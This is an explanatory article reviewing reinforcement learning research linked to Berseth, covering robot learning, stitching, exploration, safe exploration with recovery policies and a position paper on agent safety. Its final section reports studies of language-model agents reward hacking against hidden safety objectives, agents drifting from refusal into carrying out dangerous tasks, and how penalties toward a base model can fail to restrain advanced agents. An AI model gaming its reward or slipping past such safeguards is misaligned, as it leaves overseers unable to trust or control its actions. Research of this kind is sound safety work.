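The other robot study used no simulator for training. In *Fully Autonomous Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Mobile Manipulation* (Sun, Orbik and colleagues, 2021), a small wheeled robot with an arm and a camera learned to pick up socks and toys from the floor. The system, ReLMM, had no map and no information about where the objects were. It used one policy for driving and another for grasping.

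Six neural networks predicted the chance of a successful grasp at different points in front of the robot. The system added a bonus where the six disagreed, so the robot was more likely to try grasps whose results were uncertain. The highest combined score also set the probability that the robot would stop to attempt a grasp. After an attempt, the robot held its gripper up to the camera to check whether it had picked anything up. The driving policy received a reward of 0 for a successful grasp and −1 otherwise, so it learned to reach objects quickly.

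Normally, someone would have to scatter the objects again after the robot had collected them. With ReLMM, the robot did this itself during training. After each successful grasp, it drove to a random spot, put the object down and drove away. If it had put the object back where it found it, it could have kept picking up the same one without learning to search.

An untrained grasping policy gives the driving policy almost no successes to learn from, so the researchers usually began by having the stationary robot practice 2,000 grasps on an object in front of it. A person had to push the object back within reach about 5 percent of the time. The table compares the result with a controller the researchers wrote by hand, and with a robot that had learned to grasp but drove at random. The percentages are the share of objects collected in 15 minutes.

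| Room | ReLMM | Hand-written controller | Learned grasping, random driving | ReLMM training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 88% | 75% | 52% | 25.1 hours |
| Obstacles | 93% | 88% | 38% | 36.2 hours |
| Varied objects | 63% | 56% | 22% | 35.7 hours |
| Obstacles and rugs | 78% | 65% | 20% | 50.9 hours |

This is where the headline figure of about 40 hours comes from. A version without the supervised grasping practice took 63.5 hours in the room without obstacles and collected 77 percent. With varied objects it took 99.5 hours and collected 75 percent, more than the faster version. People still had to change the battery about every five hours and sometimes freed objects stuck in corners.

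*Fully autonomous real-world reinforcement learning with applications to mobile manipulation* (Orbik, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a later article that Berseth co-wrote, concludes that a learning system will eventually beat a hand-coded one. The results suggest this, especially in the room with rugs, where a white pattern on the carpet interfered with the hand-coded controller. ReLMM was also still improving there after 50 hours. But the researchers trained each method only once per room, and some of the differences between methods are small. They also tested ReLMM in the same room it had trained in, so the scores don't measure how well it would do in a new one.

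Later systems have taken on harder tasks. In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL* (2024), Mendonca, Panov and colleagues trained four-legged Spot robots on four tasks, including moving chairs and sweeping, with an average success rate of 80 percent. But resets are still common. In *RoboRSI* (2026), a household robot learned to clear a floor over 104 runs and 24 hours of operation, and each run began with the room restored to the same layout.

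## What has Berseth's Montréal work found about generalization and safety?

In Montréal, Berseth has studied how agents handle new situations much more than he did at Berkeley. He told TalkRL that a lot of his recent research was on generalization in planning.

### Joining old trips into new ones

Berseth gives the example of someone who has walked from home to the metro and taken it to one place. Another day, that person can take it somewhere else without learning the walk again. Researchers call joining parts of separate experiences into a new plan *stitching*.

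Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, studied whether an agent can stitch if it learns purely by imitation. In *goal-conditioned imitation*, the agent trains on recorded journeys, and each training example pairs a moment in a journey with a place reached later in the same journey. The policy learns that, to reach that place, it should do what the traveller did at that moment.

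Suppose the records contain two journeys, one from home to the metro to the office and the other from the gym to the metro to a museum. The policy is trained to go from home to the office and from the gym to the museum, but never from home to the museum. Its training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will take a sensible route from home to the museum.

Q-learning and SARSA, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, use *temporal difference* (TD) learning instead. They work out the value of a state from the value of the next one:

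value of a state = reward for the step + γ × value of the next state

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Say that arriving at the museum earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The gym journey shows that the metro is one step from the museum, so the metro has a value of 1. The office journey shows that walking from home leads to the metro, so home has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent can therefore learn to walk to the metro, even though no recorded journey went from home to the museum.

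More journeys of the same two kinds wouldn't help the imitator. Ghugare and colleagues used a five-state example to prove that this kind of mismatch can occur. In it, some start-goal pairs never occur in a single journey, however much data researchers collect. They define a policy's *combinatorial generalization* as its success on pairs that a mixture of all the travellers' habits could connect, minus its success on pairs from single journeys.

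They also found that a popular set of test mazes, D4RL, didn't really test for stitching, because most of its test pairs already occurred in the training data. That may explain why imitation had scored well there. On new datasets without this overlap, two well-known imitation methods, RvS and Decision Transformer, performed poorly. Giving Decision Transformer ten times as much training data or more layers barely helped.

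The researchers addressed this by changing some of the goals. Their program groups similar states, so the metro platform falls into the same group in both journeys. When a training example has the platform as its goal, the program sometimes replaces that goal with a place reached later in the other journey, such as the museum. The policy is then trained on an example that starts at home and has the museum as its goal, and walking to the metro is still the right action.

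This *data augmentation* improved RvS on five of six maze tasks. On the four tasks with camera images, it improved RvS on all four and Decision Transformer on three. Success rose by up to a factor of 2.5. However, the method requires a measure of which states are close together, and simple distance can be misleading. For example, two spots on either side of a wall are close in a straight line but far apart on foot.

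Berseth's laboratory has since tried to get the same effect without grouping states. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) changed how the network encodes states by training it, alongside imitation, to predict the encoding of a state *k* steps later in the journey. The program draws *k* at random with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), so the predicted state is usually a short way ahead and occasionally a long way. The museum often follows the metro, so the two get similar encodings, and a policy that has learned to reach the metro is more likely to set off correctly for the museum.

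The method, BYOL-γ, raised average success from 26 to 35 percent on eight datasets from OGBench, a newer benchmark. Predicting only one step ahead gave no average improvement, so the longer predictions seem to matter. Most of the gain came on tasks without camera images. Lawson and colleagues also reported the best of four settings for each environment, which gave BYOL-γ an advantage over plain imitation, which doesn't have the setting. In the largest maze, every method failed to reach the distant goals.

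In the same experiments, however, two TD learning methods, implicit value learning and implicit Q-learning, averaged only 16 and 8 percent, below plain imitation. Implicit value learning did beat imitation in one large maze, by 18 percent to 3. TD learning makes stitching possible by backing up values, but it is unstable on a fixed dataset, and this instability can probably hurt performance more than stitching helps.

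*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, a 2026 paper from the laboratory, again changes the goals used in training. Its method, TD-Aug, uses a learned model to predict places the agent could reach by combining what it already knows, and trains the policy with those places as goals. This improved results on OGBench's stitching tasks. Other researchers have moved back towards using value estimates. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025), for example, describes an imitation method that takes the highest estimated value as an extra input.

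### Good experience, poorly used

An agent may score poorly because it never found a good strategy, or because it found one and failed to learn it. In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) compares the first case, a problem with exploration, to a builder who never finds a good house design. The second, a problem with *exploitation*, is like a builder who builds a good house once and can't do it again. For a neural network, exploitation depends on how well training turns experience into a policy.

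Berseth separates the two by looking at the best attempt the agent made during training. In a game without randomness, replaying the moves from that attempt would earn the same score again. Berseth calls this replay the *experience optimal policy*, and defines

practical sub-optimality = value of the experience optimal policy − value of the learned policy

If the gap is large, the agent isn't learning enough from what it has found. If the gap is small but the score is still low, the agent needs to explore better. In a random game, the best attempt may just be lucky, so in a post about the study, Berseth also averages the top 5 percent of attempts, either from all of training or from the agent's recent memory.

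The study used two popular algorithms: DQN, which learns the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The agents' best experience scored two to three times as high as the learned policy. In many environments, this gap was larger than the policy's improvement since the start of training. Training for longer didn't close it. Adding RND, the novelty bonus that Berseth had compared with SMiRL at Berkeley, widened the gap because the agents found better experience faster than they could learn from it. Larger networks also widened the gap.

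The factor of two should be interpreted carefully, because an agent's best attempts always beat its average. Suppose its scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. The top 5 percent will average about 203, even if there is nothing left to learn. A more convincing test used a version of Space Invaders with no randomness, in which Berseth also removed the randomness from the learned policy. A large gap remained, which luck can't explain.

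The finding is slightly awkward for Berseth, who is very enthusiastic about exploration. He told TalkRL, before the first RLC meeting, that exploration is almost one of the most important features of reinforcement learning, and he worried that research on learning from fixed datasets was leading people to see it as a defect. In his view, supervised learning can reproduce what people already know how to do, but only reinforcement learning can discover new plans. He is therefore excited about applying it to scientific discovery, where an algorithm that explores well might find designs that nobody had thought possible. He also suspects that good exploration and good generalization are closely connected.

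The contrast with supervised learning is slightly overstated, because with the right data augmentation, a policy trained by imitation can complete routes that nobody recorded, as long as each segment was recorded. In a footnote to the 2025 study, Berseth says it isn't a judgement on people who work on exploration. He started it partly to help them, so that a good exploration method wouldn't be blamed when the network failed to learn from what the method found.

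### New bodies and fewer falls

A policy can also fail to generalize because the robot is different. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) introduces the Quadrupedal World Model, a learned simulator that takes a description of a four-legged robot's body and predicts how that body will move. Policies trained inside it worked on unseen four-legged bodies without further training. An ordinary policy given the same description did equally well on the training robots, but its performance dropped on new ones.

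Physical robots also fall while they explore. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common precaution, a second controller called the *recovery policy* that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. In this paper, the robot leaves that region when its height or tilt is too far from normal standing. The learner regains control once the robot is steady. The safe region is deliberately narrow, so the recovery policy takes over much more often than the robot would have fallen. Berseth wrote the paper with Elham Daneshmand and Hsiu-Chin Lin of McGill University and Mila, and Majid Khadiv of the Technical University of Munich.

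The precaution interferes with learning. PPO makes an action more likely if things went well afterwards, and it assumes the learner chose that action. Suppose the learner proposes a lunge that would end in a fall, and the recovery policy takes a careful step instead. If the training program records the lunge, as one earlier approach does, the lunge gets credit for the rescue. Recording the careful step is also a mistake, since the learner didn't choose it.

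The usual statistical correction multiplies each step by the ratio of the learner's probability of choosing the action to the recovery policy's. But many recovery policies always choose the same action in a given state, so they have no spread of probabilities to divide by and the ratio is undefined.

SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update but keeps their consequences in the reward. The direction of the update is the average, over many attempts, of

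R × Σ ∇ log π(a | s), with the sum taken only over steps inside the safe region

where R is the total reward for the attempt, π(a | s) is the learner's probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, and ∇ log π gives the change in the network's weights that would make the action more likely. Nothing is lost by leaving the other steps out. Changing the learner's weights doesn't change how the recovery policy acts, so those steps contribute exactly zero to the gradient. The estimate is therefore unbiased for the reward that the two controllers earn together, though the full algorithm still includes PPO's usual approximations.

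The full method also calculates values during a rescue from what actually happened, and trains the learner to copy the recovery policy's actions only from successful rescues. The safe region grows during training, so the learner gradually has to manage more by itself.

The researchers tested SafeExplorer in simulation on HalfCheetah, Ant (a four-legged figure) and a model of the Go1 robot. The table gives average falls over ten training runs. The last column also counts all the falls from training the recovery policy, as if that policy were used for only one run.

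| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction with recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the relevant one for anyone who doesn't already have a recovery policy, and its gains are much smaller. They grow if several training runs share the same recovery policy. SafeExplorer also matched or beat PPO's final reward in all three cases.

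On Ant, SafeExplorer reached the researchers' standard for success in all ten runs, even though its recovery policy completed only 70 to 91 percent of rescues in a test. None of the five competing methods reached the standard in any run. SafeExplorer's success depended on copying only successful rescues, since versions without that restriction reached the standard in at most two of ten runs. The unbiased estimator is the part of the method with a theorem, but it wasn't the main reason for the success and needs the other parts to be useful. On HalfCheetah, the estimator without the other additions earned the lowest reward of any version.

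The comparison with other safe learning methods is also closer than the headline result suggests. On HalfCheetah, two methods that penalize falls and use no recovery policy had 17 and 9 falls, about as few as SafeExplorer, though they earned less reward. On Go1, the recovery policy was still in control about 5 percent of the time at the end of training, so it has to stay on the robot afterwards. A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. In trials with another simulated walker, one led to about three times as many falls as PPO.

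Daneshmand and colleagues report no results on a physical robot. *SLowRL*, also on Berseth's publication list at Mila, covers the next stage, adjusting a simulator-trained policy on real hardware. It limits the change in each layer of the network to a single direction, so that the policy has fewer ways to go wrong.

### Is agent safety an old problem?

Handing over control when things look bad is also useful beyond robotics. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe a theoretical general agent that yields to a safe mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold. They prove that the agent can still learn to do about as well as its best mentor in the long run.

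*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2026), a position paper, makes a much broader claim about such connections. It is about AI agents, systems that answer questions and also take actions, such as running code or booking a trip. Berseth and Tabitha Edith Lee wrote it with Reginald McLean, Montaser Mohammedalamen, Kevin Roice, Patrick Pilarski, Marlos Machado, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac and Benjamin Rosman. Mila gives the venue as AIWILD at ICML, which matches ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild*.

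The authors note that the way people set up these agents matches the definition of a reinforcement learning problem. An agent receives observations, gets feedback on its progress and chooses actions whose consequences may only appear much later. For a coding agent, the observations might be files and error messages, the actions might be edits and commands, and the feedback might be whether the tests pass. The authors therefore argue that the failures people now see in deployed agents are cases of problems that reinforcement learning researchers have formalized for decades, and that the field's safety research offers tools to diagnose and address them. They recommend that the two groups deliberately collaborate, which would give agent researchers established frameworks and reinforcement learning researchers real problems to test their theories on.

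Some good independent evidence supports the diagnosis. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) collected small test worlds for reinforcement learning agents and divided safety problems into two types. In a *specification problem*, the reward differs from what the designer wants. In a *robustness problem*, the two are the same, but the agent may still behave unsafely. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these worlds into text and gave them to language models. Without any training on the tasks, the models showed the same specification problem, earning high visible reward while doing worse on the hidden safety objective.

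Agents can also fail when they act over many steps. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that first refuse a dangerous task or urge caution, but later carry it out. The study traces this to the agent's control loop and not to language alone, which supports the position paper. Simple fixed checks on actions would have caught every recorded case of this drift before the agent acted. But the researchers ran the checks on old logs, so they couldn't see how an agent would respond to being blocked.

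The claim about tools is harder to defend. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, warn that if an agent's reward differs even rarely from what its designers want, its behaviour can be very bad. A common safeguard is to penalize the agent for straying from a trusted policy. For language models, that policy is usually the base model, trained to predict human text. Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty can stop being reliable for an advanced agent when the base model only predicts what a trusted person would do. An unsure predictor has to give some probability to strange actions, so the penalty for taking them may be small.

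Cohen and colleagues were not replying to Berseth and his co-authors, and their argument supports Berseth's approach in one respect, because they also treat language models as reinforcement learning agents and use the field's theory to find the flaw. Their proposed alternative, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", comes from the same theory but remains theoretical. In practice, someone still has to specify the agent's goal and what counts as danger. SafeExplorer can use height and tilt to detect danger. An agent told to "sort out my inbox" has no similar measure, and no one can write down a complete reward for it either.

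The position paper partly allows for this objection. It predicts that work on AI agents will expose fundamental gaps in reinforcement learning's benchmarks and theory, which is a fairly large concession if one of those gaps is how to specify the reward.
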